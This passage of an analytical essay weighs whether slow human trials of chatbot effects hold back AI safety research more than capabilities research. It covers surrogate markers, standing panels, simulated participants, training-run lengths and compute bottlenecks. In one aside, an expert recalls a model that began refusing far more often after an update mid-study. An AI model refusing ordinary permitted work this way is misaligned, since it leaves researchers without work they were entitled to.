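Researchers can thus study a period that has already passed instead of waiting, provided the event was close to random and someone recorded the outcome. Where the event was not close to random, they get quick answers that leave open whether the chatbot caused the difference. Those answers may still be enough to decide which question deserves a long trial.

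### When the model changes before the study ends

Researchers who do wait also have to deal with new models replacing the ones they study. Paskov and colleagues observe that a rigorous study of long tasks can take months or years from design to completion, and that both the AI and the research question can change in that time.

The model can change while the study is running. One expert described planning an experiment with publicly available models that could run code. The team then began to see many more refusals from what was supposed to be the same model, and no longer had access to the earlier version. The expert said that a team that did not notice such an update over three months would be "comparing apples and oranges".

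The harm from a model update during a trial depends on who gets it. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the same group receive different treatments, and the comparison between groups may no longer be fair. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison can still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product instead of one model. For a question such as whether a year of using ChatGPT weakens people's writing, the changing product may be what researchers want to study, since that is what people use.

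The experts asked developers to guarantee that a model version will stay available for the length of a study, though the results would still describe an old model. Researchers can run a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI systems, on a new model the same day, but another expert pointed out that repeating a trial means recruiting a new group of people.

Researchers could remove part of that burden with a standing panel, a large group of people whom they measure regularly and who have agreed to take part in one study after another. When a new model comes out, the researchers would give it to a randomly chosen part of the panel that week, while others keep the previous model or go without. In the 52-week example, design, ethics approval and recruitment took 16 weeks, and researchers with a panel would already have done most of that work.

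The study would still need 24 weeks of exposure and follow-up, but the panel would give the team useful evidence earlier. After four weeks, the team could compare the new model's users with earlier models' users at the same point. If the two groups already differ, the old results probably don't carry over to the new model, and the team learns this 20 weeks early. If they match, that is some reason to expect the later weeks to match too, but no guarantee.

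A panel could also fix the design with overlapping groups. If researchers choose at random who starts using a chatbot in January, April and July, then by October the earlier and later starters differ only by chance, apart from how long they have used it, as long as the team keeps measuring the people who quit. But someone has to set up the panel well before the answers are needed.

Panels also have weaknesses. Someone who has used one model for 20 weeks is no longer a new user when the next one arrives, so the panel needs a steady supply of newcomers. More people drop out of longer studies, and frequent tests tire participants or make them better at the tests. The group without a chatbot would be the hardest to maintain. One expert remarked that a clinical trial patient who is not given the drug probably cannot get it elsewhere, whereas anyone with internet access can use a chatbot. Parikh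 and colleagues report that 57% of US adults already use generative AI for at least one personal purpose.

### Studying a trait instead of a model

The other remedy is to run the slow trial once, on a trait that many models share, and then measure how much of that trait each new model has.

Kirk and colleagues did this for friendliness, scoring 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 rated the models' answers from 1 to 10 for how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. It also rated answers from the steered Llama at the five settings used in the trial. Matching the two sets of scores gave each model a position on the Llama's steering scale. The median 2025 model was at 0.28 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39).

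That is between two settings that participants in the four-week trial used. Newer models' scores were rising by 0.95 points a year, and in a separate test, one full unit on the dial was worth about 2.4 points on a similar scale. If both figures held, which is a rough assumption, the typical model would have reached +0.5 about seven months after the 2025 median and +1 a little over a year after that. The trial has no results for settings above +1.

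The trend makes the method more useful because it allows a forecast. Attachment in the trial peaked at +0.5, so a developer could infer that making a 2025 model slightly friendlier would probably make people more attached to it, and that making it much friendlier might not. A developer could learn little about the next model from a trial of one, because the relation between friendliness and attachment is a curve.

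Matching models by friendliness score leaves some gaps. Each model answered each prompt once, whereas the participants talked to theirs for 20 days or more, and a single reply may not show friendliness that builds up over a month. An AI judged the answers, and the team checked its judgments against human raters only for the steered Llama. The largest gap is that equally friendly models may differ in other ways that affect people. Researchers could test how much this matters by choosing two very different models with the same score and giving each to a separate group for a month. If the groups had similar outcomes, friendliness would account for most of the effect.

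The method would also work for skill loss if researchers could find the right trait. A plausible one is how much of a task the system does when a user asks for help. A trial could compare a chatbot that writes a whole letter, one that offers an outline and one that only comments on the user's draft. Researchers could then score any new model on that scale in an afternoon. The trial would still need months of exposure and follow-up, and the team would have to start again if the right trait turned out to be a different one.

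Even a good trait scale goes out of date, because people change too. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that participants studied again six months later would be more familiar with AI and would perform differently. The British adults in the friendliness trial talked to a warm chatbot in the spring of 2025. People who have since spent a year with warmer ones may find +0.5 ordinary, so researchers would have to remeasure the curve periodically. How often would depend on how fast people's habits change, not on how often companies release models.

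## Early markers and simulated people as substitutes for waiting

Instead of waiting until week 24 to measure a panel, a team could try to predict the result from an early marker measured at week 4. It could also ask AI models to play the participants and simulate the 24 weeks in an afternoon. If either method worked well enough, premise 3 would be false.

### What a marker has to capture

Doctors routinely use early markers, which statisticians call surrogates. Cancer researchers often measure tumour shrinkage because learning whether patients live longer would take years. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when such a substitution is valid. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the marker, so among patients with the same marker value, knowing who got the treatment should not help a researcher predict who will do well.

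That same year, doctors in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because the drugs were killing patients. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and both drugs suppress extra beats. The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The marker had improved as doctors hoped, but the drugs probably also provoked fatal rhythms, which the count of extra beats did not measure.

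Even when a change affects the outcome only through the marker, the marker can mislead if something hidden affects both. People with a lot of free time may talk more to a chatbot in their first week and also be more likely to use it six months later. A redesign that makes everyone talk more in week one gives nobody more free time, so it will raise use at six months by less than past data suggest. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such hidden causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. Short-term engagement can even rise while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

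### The surrogate index

One marker rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. The first is a new short trial, which records who got the treatment and what the markers were. The second is an older set that followed people long enough to record the late outcome as well as the markers, though it need not say who was treated. From the older data, the researchers estimate

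index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index is the average late outcome Y among people with marker values s and personal characteristics x, such as age. Researchers calculate the index for everyone in the new trial. The difference between the two groups' average indices is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose the relationships are linear, and an older panel shows that each extra point on a person's week-4 letter predicts 0.8 more points at week 24, while each extra percentage point in the share of letters they draft themselves predicts another 0.1. In a new four-week trial, chatbot users' letters score 1 point lower than other people's, and the share they draft themselves is 40 percentage points lower. The predicted effect at week 24 is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−40), or −4.8 points, compared with the 1-point loss in the week-4 letters alone.

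The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that chance, or something as good as chance, decided who got the treatment in the short trial, which randomisation ensures. The second is that all the markers together meet Prentice's criterion. This would fail if the chatbot also dulled people's sense of what a good letter sounds like and neither marker picked that up. The third is comparability, meaning that the same marker values lead to the same late outcome in both sets of data. This would fail if people in the older panel drafted few letters because they had little to write, while people in the trial drafted few because the chatbot did it for them.

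Using more markers makes Prentice's criterion more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. Clicks predict sales well for informative advertisements, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for data with hidden causes.

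Researchers can't check Prentice's criterion with these two datasets, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if the criterion is in doubt and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. A team can get a range of possible effects by assuming a limit on the effect outside the markers, but the most reliable source for that limit is a long study.

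### Nine years of job-training data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had randomised people in several counties and tracked their employment for nine years (36 quarters). Athey and colleagues built the index from 13,725 people in three counties, then tried to predict the nine-year effect in a fourth, Riverside, using only its early quarters. The programme had raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

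| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect the index predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's early gains were large and then faded, so extrapolating from the first year and a half would have given nearly twice the true effect. The index came within half a point of the true effect using the same six quarters. With three or fewer quarters of data it failed, because the markers had not yet captured the whole effect. A direct test showed this: people in the programme still did markedly better or worse than others with the same early records.

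This result is impressive because it would have cut a nine-year wait to eighteen months. But predicting later employment from earlier employment is easier than predicting most slow changes. The late outcome was also an average over all 36 quarters, so it included the first six. And the researchers needed the full nine years of data to learn that six quarters were enough and three were not.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) had similar success with customer revenue. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue, but the researchers had to wait the full 18 months to confirm this.

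### What online platforms have learned

Large websites and apps face the same problem thousands of times a year, because they test most changes for a few weeks but care about what users do over months. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. They think the same problem may arise for changes to a chatbot's model or standing instructions.

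The experts' experience favours short tests. Long-term effects often differ in size from short-term ones, but rarely in direction. At Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes from Netflix's data that the benefit of running more and faster tests outweighs the lost reliability. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest marker, an early measurement of the long-term outcome itself.

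The exceptions matter more for safety. Early effects tend to reverse when a change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the rules that push down low-quality posts, such as clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. Facebook also tried sending people only the notifications most relevant to them. These users spent less time on the site than the comparison group at first, but more after a year.

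Many worries about chatbots are that they may please people in the first month and harm them later, for example by flattering them or doing their work for them. The 95% figure can't be applied to these questions. It also concerns business outcomes, which may not show whether a customer who keeps coming back is satisfied, dependent or both.

Sigerson and colleagues raise a further difficulty, which affects exposure and follow-up differently. A permanent change keeps affecting people after the short test ends, which breaks the usual surrogacy assumption. Someone who uses a chatbot for 24 weeks is still using it in weeks 5 to 24, and no measurement at week 4 can record the effect of use that has not happened yet. A research team could assume that each week changes people in the same way as the one before, but that assumption fails when an effect starts late.

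The assumption is more believable when markers replace a follow-up than when they replace part of the exposure. Once people have stopped using the chatbot, it can no longer affect them directly, and good markers might show whether its effect will last. In the letter-writing trial, if automation sped up all the other work tenfold, replacing the 12-week follow-up with markers taken at the end of the exposure would cut the study from 26.8 weeks to 14.8.

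### Which markers might work for chatbot users

Enjoyment is the easiest thing to ask people about, but early ratings of it were a poor guide to later effects in the four-week friendliness trial. The friendly chatbots' advantage in engagement shrank over the twenty sessions, and first-day ratings would have overstated their later appeal almost threefold. Those ratings would have been an even worse marker of attachment, because people's sadness at parting from the chatbot rose over the same weeks.

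Early results were a better guide to later ones for questions about what people did with the chatbot. Discussing feelings rather than policy made people rely on the chatbot more and feel more comfortable confiding in it, and both effects grew over the month. A team that stopped after a week would have found both effects in the right direction, at about 70% of the final size for reliance and about 45% for confiding. These comparisons end at the fourth week, so they don't show whether reliance in week one predicts dependence after a year.

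Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, suggest several other candidates. Some are validated psychological questionnaires on loneliness, attachment or mental effort. Others would use software to estimate a person's state from what they write in conversations. A third kind tracks how a measurement changes over time. For example, ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one mention in each of ten weekly conversations may be a sign of growing trouble. Mitchell and colleagues also want researchers to look for inflection points, where a slow change starts to speed up.

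Tracking how a change develops could help with effects that start late, since a team might notice the change accelerating before the harm is large. It cannot help if the early weeks show no sign of the effect. Reading the conversations suits automated research because software could process millions of them overnight. But people don't write down everything they feel, and Mitchell and colleagues caution that a user who doesn't mention a psychological problem may still have one. Their paper proposes these markers but doesn't test any of them.

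Prentice's criterion gives some guidance on which markers to try first, because a good marker lies on the path by which the chatbot changes the person. If people lose the ability to write letters through lack of practice, how much they still write themselves is a better candidate than their opinion of the chatbot. A company could measure this from its logs by comparing each draft with what the user finally sent. For dependence, one candidate is whether people start taking problems to the chatbot that they used to take to friends. I expect both to be better markers than enjoyment, but this is a guess about causes, and doctors' reasonable guess that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives turned out to be wrong.

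### Simulated participants in classic experiments

Replacing human participants with simulated ones would remove the wait. The accuracy of a simulation is easiest to test where the human results are already known. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 well-known psychology and economics experiments, published between 1946 and 2007, and ran them with AI models in place of people. They chose experiments whose results other researchers had replicated, such as the finding that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

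The researchers tested ten models, each in four versions. The first had no instructions about whom to play, the second was told to act as a participant in a psychology study, the third was given an age, gender and occupation drawn from the original sample, and the fourth was given those details and a life story. The simulated samples were as large as the human ones. The models answered trial by trial, and the researchers ran each study's original statistical analysis on the answers.

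One score measured whether the human and simulated data supported the same conclusion about an effect. For each test, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability that the effect exists given the human data, π_h, and given the simulated data, π_a. The basic form of the score is

π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

which is the probability that both have the effect or both lack it. Because the human effects were so well established, π_h was nearly always close to 1, and the score came down to whether the simulation found the effect too. The average for single models was 0.40, and the best combination of model and instructions reached 0.53. These middling averages hide an all-or-nothing pattern, in which the models reproduced some effects closely and missed others almost completely.

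The other score measured whether the effects were the right size. A perfect repeat with new human participants would score about 0.93, allowing for chance, and the best simulation scored 0.27. The main problem was that the models predicted poorly which effects would be larger. The correlation between human and simulated effect sizes was never above 0.31. This is a serious weakness for safety research, because an obvious use of simulation is choosing which of several chatbot designs most needs a long human trial.

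Adding personal details improved agreement for nine of the ten models. Adding life stories brought no consistent further gain, and mixing several models made agreement worse. The models often recognised the famous experiments but still failed to answer as a human sample would. Several of the ten were small, cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Liu and colleagues found no sign that larger models did better, but a stronger set of models might do so.

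The benchmark does not test slow change, because Liu and colleagues left out studies that a simulation could not feasibly repeat, such as long training programmes and brain scans.

### Thirty simulated days with an AI companion

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a longer period, a month of daily use, to test whether companion chatbots remain safe for children, teenagers and young adults. Simulation has an advantage here besides speed, because deliberately exposing real children to a harmful chatbot would be unethical.

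Each simulated user had a background, a way of speaking and a set of psychological variables between 0 and 1, such as separation anxiety. At the start of a simulated day, one AI model turned these variables into a private monologue. Another model suggested three possible events, and a partly random process chose one. A third model then spoke as the child or young adult in up to seven exchanges a day with the chatbot under test. At the end of the day, an AI "director" read the conversation and adjusted each variable by no more than 0.2. Summaries of earlier days served as the user's memory.

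The team ran 432 of these 30-day stories, covering six chatbots, four age groups, six kinds of risk and three levels of psychological vulnerability. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the chatbot's behaviour each day from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent). When a score fell to 0 or 1, GPT-4.1 looked for earlier replies that might have led to it, and the team lowered the scores for the days of those replies by one point.

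Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that a stable estimate takes about 20 simulated days, or 140 exchanges. They base this largely on the share of stories in which the chatbot's average score so far was at least as high as its day 1 score. By day 30, that share had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the chatbot.

This measure would fall even if the chatbots never changed. It starts at 100%, because on day 1 the average is the day-1 score. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to score 3 or 4 each day. The average can never drop below the starting score in the half of the stories that start with a 3, but in the other half it does so at the first 3. The share of stories whose average has stayed at or above the starting score falls to 75% on day 2 and 62.5% on day 3, then settles at 50%, although the chatbot is as safe on day 30 as on day 1. The real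 chatbots may have got worse, but a fall to around half is not good evidence of it.

Shen and colleagues checked the AI judge by having three experts score 100 of the conversations without seeing its scores. Agreement was substantial (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). Shen and colleagues report no comparison between the simulated users and real young people. The check therefore supports the judge's scoring of what the chatbot said, but does not show whether any child would have responded as the simulated child did.

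More importantly, the simulation could not have shown how fast people change, because its designers fixed that in advance. The software limited change to 0.2 a day, and a model set how much lonelier a user became after each conversation. Such a simulation is a useful safety test of how a chatbot treats someone who is growing lonelier, and it needs no waiting, but it can't show whether the chatbot makes people lonely. Shen and colleagues partly recognise this. They say their aim was faithful behaviour for probing safety, rather than a representative sample of users.

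Mitchell and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Simulated conversations become less realistic over long periods, models tend to stereotype the people they play, and a simulation cannot reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the model's training data. The last limitation is a serious problem for studying long-term chatbot use, since few people have written about its effects and most of them had no comparison group.

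A direct test would compare simulated change with real change over the same weeks, which neither of these studies does. A team could start with the four-week friendliness trial, giving simulated participants the same chatbots for 20 sessions to see whether their enjoyment faded while their sadness at parting grew. The published results might be in the models' training data, so a better test would record the simulation's predictions before a new trial finished. That trial would still take its usual time, and making the predictions would add almost nothing to it.

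### The first check has to be slow

Both substitutes have to be checked against the long-term data they are meant to replace. Suppose a team claims that markers at week 4 predict people's writing at week 24. Testing this means comparing the predictions with real letters from week 24, so the first team to rely on the markers must either wait 24 weeks or trust them unchecked. The same goes for a simulation of those weeks. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and report a consensus at their workshop that nobody can validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments.

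Old data can sometimes spare researchers this wait, as they did for job training. But to check a marker fully, the data must include a randomly assigned treatment, the marker and the late outcome, and studies of chatbots have barely begun to collect all three. Data without a randomised treatment are much less reliable. The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on how many advertisements listeners would tolerate, which let researchers compare non-experimental estimates of the long-term effect with the effect the experiment measured. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

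### Whether the wait is a one-off cost

Researchers may have to do the slow check of early markers against long-term outcomes only once. Athey and colleagues hope for a "library" of surrogate indices, each listing the smallest set of markers that has matched a particular long-term outcome across several studies. If six quarters of records turn out to be enough for many job-training programmes, the next programme won't need a nine-year study.

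If automation made everything except the period of use ten times faster, the first letter-writing study would take 26.8 weeks. If that study showed that four weeks of use were enough to predict the rest, each later study would take 6.8 weeks, about 7.6 times as fast as the original 52. That speedup is well above METR's highest estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. A validated marker could therefore let safety research easily keep up with model improvement on questions that researchers study repeatedly.

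One slow study may not be enough to choose the markers, however. Sigerson and colleagues say that a team learning an index from experiments alone needs at least as many long experiments as the index has markers. A single trial with many versions of a chatbot can supply many comparisons, as the friendliness trial did with its 20 combinations. But those combinations had only about 100 people each, and small groups create a false pattern. A group that happens to contain unusually keen people will score high at week 4 and again at week 24, so the early score will seem to predict the late one even if the chatbots made no difference. Larger groups reduce this error without lengthening the trial, so a company with many users could get the data it needs mostly by adding participants rather than time.

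It is harder to settle how long a marker stays valid. The workshop's experts generally found that an index works well only for the kind of experiment it was built from, and that it goes out of date as the experiments change. An index built from experiments on notifications can badly mispredict the effects of changes to ranking. For chatbots, a new version with the same manner and slightly better prose probably counts as the same kind. A version that speaks aloud, remembers years of conversation or writes letters before the user asks might affect people in a new way that the old markers would not capture. New models come out faster than long trials finish, so researchers can't always check the old markers against a long trial before a new model is released.

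Developers can also make a marker unreliable by optimizing for it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to train chatbots on measures of long-term harm, so that the systems learn to avoid it. If developers did this with a marker, they would be optimizing the measure they relied on to detect harm, and would need another long study to learn whether the harm had also fallen.

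An early marker can substitute for waiting when researchers ask repeated questions about similar systems, but not when the kind of harm or chatbot is new. Researchers can keep checking the marker without delaying anyone by publishing a prediction at week 4, continuing the trial, and comparing the prediction with the result at week 24. Several such trials would show how often the marker fails and how badly. People who acted on a wrong prediction at week 4 would still not learn of the error for 20 weeks. That delay is tolerable when the decision is easy to reverse, such as making a chatbot a little less friendly, but much less so when a school system has already stopped teaching children to write without a chatbot.

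## What holds up capabilities research

While a team waits for its week-24 results, AI companies keep improving the chatbot it is testing. Under premise 4, nothing makes those companies wait in a comparable way. But capabilities researchers also spend a lot of time waiting for chips to come free and for training runs to end. The premise holds only if their waits are shorter than those in a human trial, or easier to shorten.

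### A queue for chips and a wait for an answer

Suppose an AI company wants to test 100 changes to its training method, and each experiment takes 1,000 chips for three days. With 10,000 chips, the company can run ten experiments at a time and needs 30 days for all of them. With 100,000 chips, it can run all 100 at once and finish in three days. A shortage of chips was holding up the research, and the company could fix that by buying more.

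Even with a million chips, the company would still wait three days for each answer, unless it could spread each experiment over more chips or make it more efficient. The letter-writing trial has a similar limit, because it takes 24 weeks. Adding participants can shorten the trial if people change steadily, but not if the change starts late.

Chips are also becoming more plentiful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. It also cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, which more chips can speed up, and only 10% to the final training of models it released. Growth in capacity might slow, since local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the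 first three months of 2026.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about what would happen if their company's research labour suddenly became abundant. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times the labour, while its computing power keeps growing at the usual rate.

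Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labour would not produce enormous speedups. But the same person expected abundant labour to get more out of each experiment, by removing subtle bugs, choosing better experiments and stopping a run as soon as its result was clear.

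| Researcher | Guess for the shortest period discussed | Guess for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years (1.5 times faster) | 4 to 5 years (2 to 2.5 times) |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months (3.3 times) | None given |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years (20 times) | None given |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months (10 times) | 3 to 4 years (2.5 to 3.3 times) |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year (3 times) | 1 to 2 years (5 to 10 times) |

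Forethought summarises these guesses as 2 to 20 times faster. The middle guess in the second column is a speedup of only 3.3 times from 900 times the labour. That is not far above the limit for the letter-writing trial, which unlimited labour could make at most 2.17 times faster. A study with a year of exposure and a year of follow-up could go only about 1.3 times faster. Still, if the middle guess is right, waiting holds back capabilities research a good deal more than premise 4 suggests.

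The five researchers disagreed most about small experiments. Asked how much time a company could save by running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible, one guessed 5% and another guessed tenfold. The saving depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones. One researcher's example was training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

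The sample was only five people, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They also made their guesses before companies had today's coding agents, so their answers are better evidence of what researchers think limits them than of how large the speedup will be.

### How long training runs take

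Training a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns most of its abilities by predicting text. For the most powerful models this takes several months, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's behaviour afterwards, was much shorter but getting longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe public data on training since 2024 as scarce.

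| Wait | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiment on a model | Mostly the time it takes to write the code | Automated coding |
| Pretraining a frontier model | Several months | Better algorithms, faster chips, a smaller model |
| Exposure in the longer chatbot trials | 4 weeks | Nothing, if the question is about a month of use |
| Exposure and follow-up in the letter-writing trial | 24 weeks | A validated early marker |
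| A year of exposure | 52 weeks | A validated early marker |

One frontier pretraining run can therefore last longer than the exposure period in any chatbot trial of a month or less. Premise 4 is false if it means that capabilities researchers never wait as long as people who run human trials.

However, a company can shorten a training run. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The company could use all of that gain to train a larger model, or cut the run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. If progress became very fast, a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished, so companies would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a rapid acceleration rather than prevent it.

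Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. With that speedup, a training run that took a week in 2019 would take about 14 minutes now. A four-week trial of a chatbot still takes as long as it would have in 2019.

Capabilities researchers also have a well-tested early marker in the results of smaller training runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Companies can check such predictions each time they train a large model, but researchers who study dependence would need a long human trial for each check.

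Training runs can overlap, too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. With overlapping runs, new models can arrive every month or two even if each takes longer to train. The drawback is the same as when a new human trial starts every week, because a model that takes three months to train cannot benefit from an idea someone has in the second month. The length of this cycle matters because each model's improvements build on those of the last, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it among the things to measure to tell whether AI progress is self-reinforcing.

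### Experiments that cannot run side by side

Economists who model automated research usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. His example is a robot factory that will not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then do it again.

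In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities. One is the amount of labour, computing power and other inputs. The other is what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research into useful tasks and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If a laboratory has a million automated researchers but can keep only 10,000 of them from duplicating one another's work, the other 990,000 add nothing.

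He thinks AI research has such a ceiling because researchers have to coordinate and because experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each run.

Trammell leaves open whether the ceiling will stop AI progress from accelerating. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody knows which will happen, since researchers have barely studied the question. He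 suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

Serial depth is the closest thing in capabilities research to an exposure period, and it rules out the strictest version of premise 4, although research can shorten it. Faster chips shorten training runs, and better coordination lets more researchers contribute usefully, but nothing shortens a participant's twelve-week exposure. The need to coordinate does not favour either branch, because a million automated safety researchers would also get in each other's way.

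### Whether a shortage of chips would stop an acceleration

Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop this depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing computing power. Economists often describe such trade-offs with the formula

Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

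Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, Y cannot exceed 2^(1/|ρ|), however large L becomes.

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
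| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 13 times | 102 times |
| 0 | 30 times | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI argue that the ceiling is probably low. In other parts of the economy, labour and equipment usually complement each other, and a study of US manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, even unlimited labour would speed up AI progress less than sixfold, and the acceleration would soon fade.

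Tom Davidson, who co-wrote one of the reports that predicted an explosion, replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that research needs experiments rather than chips as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability, so the number of experiments isn't fixed even if the number of chips is. Algorithms have also kept improving over the past decade while the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs has fallen, because those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. This is evidence against the possible objection that only experiments of that size count.

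Davidson also doubts that factory data apply. In those data, the ratio of labour to equipment typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas his scenario involves labour growing many thousandfold. The data also compare more workers with fewer, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. A commenter on his essay objected to the formula itself. Suppose that AI research had today's chips but only one slow researcher. Someone who set both inputs to 1 in that world and used the factory value of ρ would conclude that no amount of extra labour could make progress more than a few times as fast, which is absurd.

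These objections are good reasons not to trust the figure of −0.4, but they don't establish a better one. Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that a lack of chips hardly matters at first but might matter a great deal later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could produce a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute within a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu made the only attempt to estimate the trade-off between labour and computing power from AI companies' own data, and that the results were inconclusive. Companies could settle the question, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, by randomly giving teams different amounts of each, though this would be expensive.

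Some evidence also supports the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms have been improving by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier-scale models but only 1.5 for small ones. If many of the best new algorithms work only at scales that were previously out of reach, a fixed stock of chips would slow their discovery.

Premise 4 can hold even if the sceptics are right. At a ρ of −0.4, capabilities research could still go more than twice as fast as the letter-writing trial in its best case. It would lose its advantage only if ρ were near −1, the lowest value in the table, and the supply of chips stopped growing.

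### A ranking of ten research areas

A forecast posted on a discussion forum, based on about a week's work, compares how much automation would help different kinds of AI research. The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then took a weighted average. The scores combined personal judgement with ratings from three AI chatbots. The two factors with the most weight were how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, and whether the area is held back by a shortage of labour or of computing power. Areas short of labour scored higher on the second factor.

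| Area | Branch | Short of labour rather than chips | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that run AI agents | Capabilities | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | Capabilities | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Training after pretraining | Capabilities | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| Controlling untrustworthy AI | Safety | 8.12 | 5.78 |
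| Understanding models' inner workings | Safety | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Supervising AI on hard tasks | Safety | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 10.00 | 4.04 |

Safety areas average 5.21 overall, compared with 6.45 for capabilities areas. Every safety area scored higher than any capabilities area on computing power. Safety's lower overall average comes mainly from feedback, where it averaged 3.4 against 7.5 for capabilities, because capabilities researchers can usually look at a benchmark score and alignment theorists cannot.

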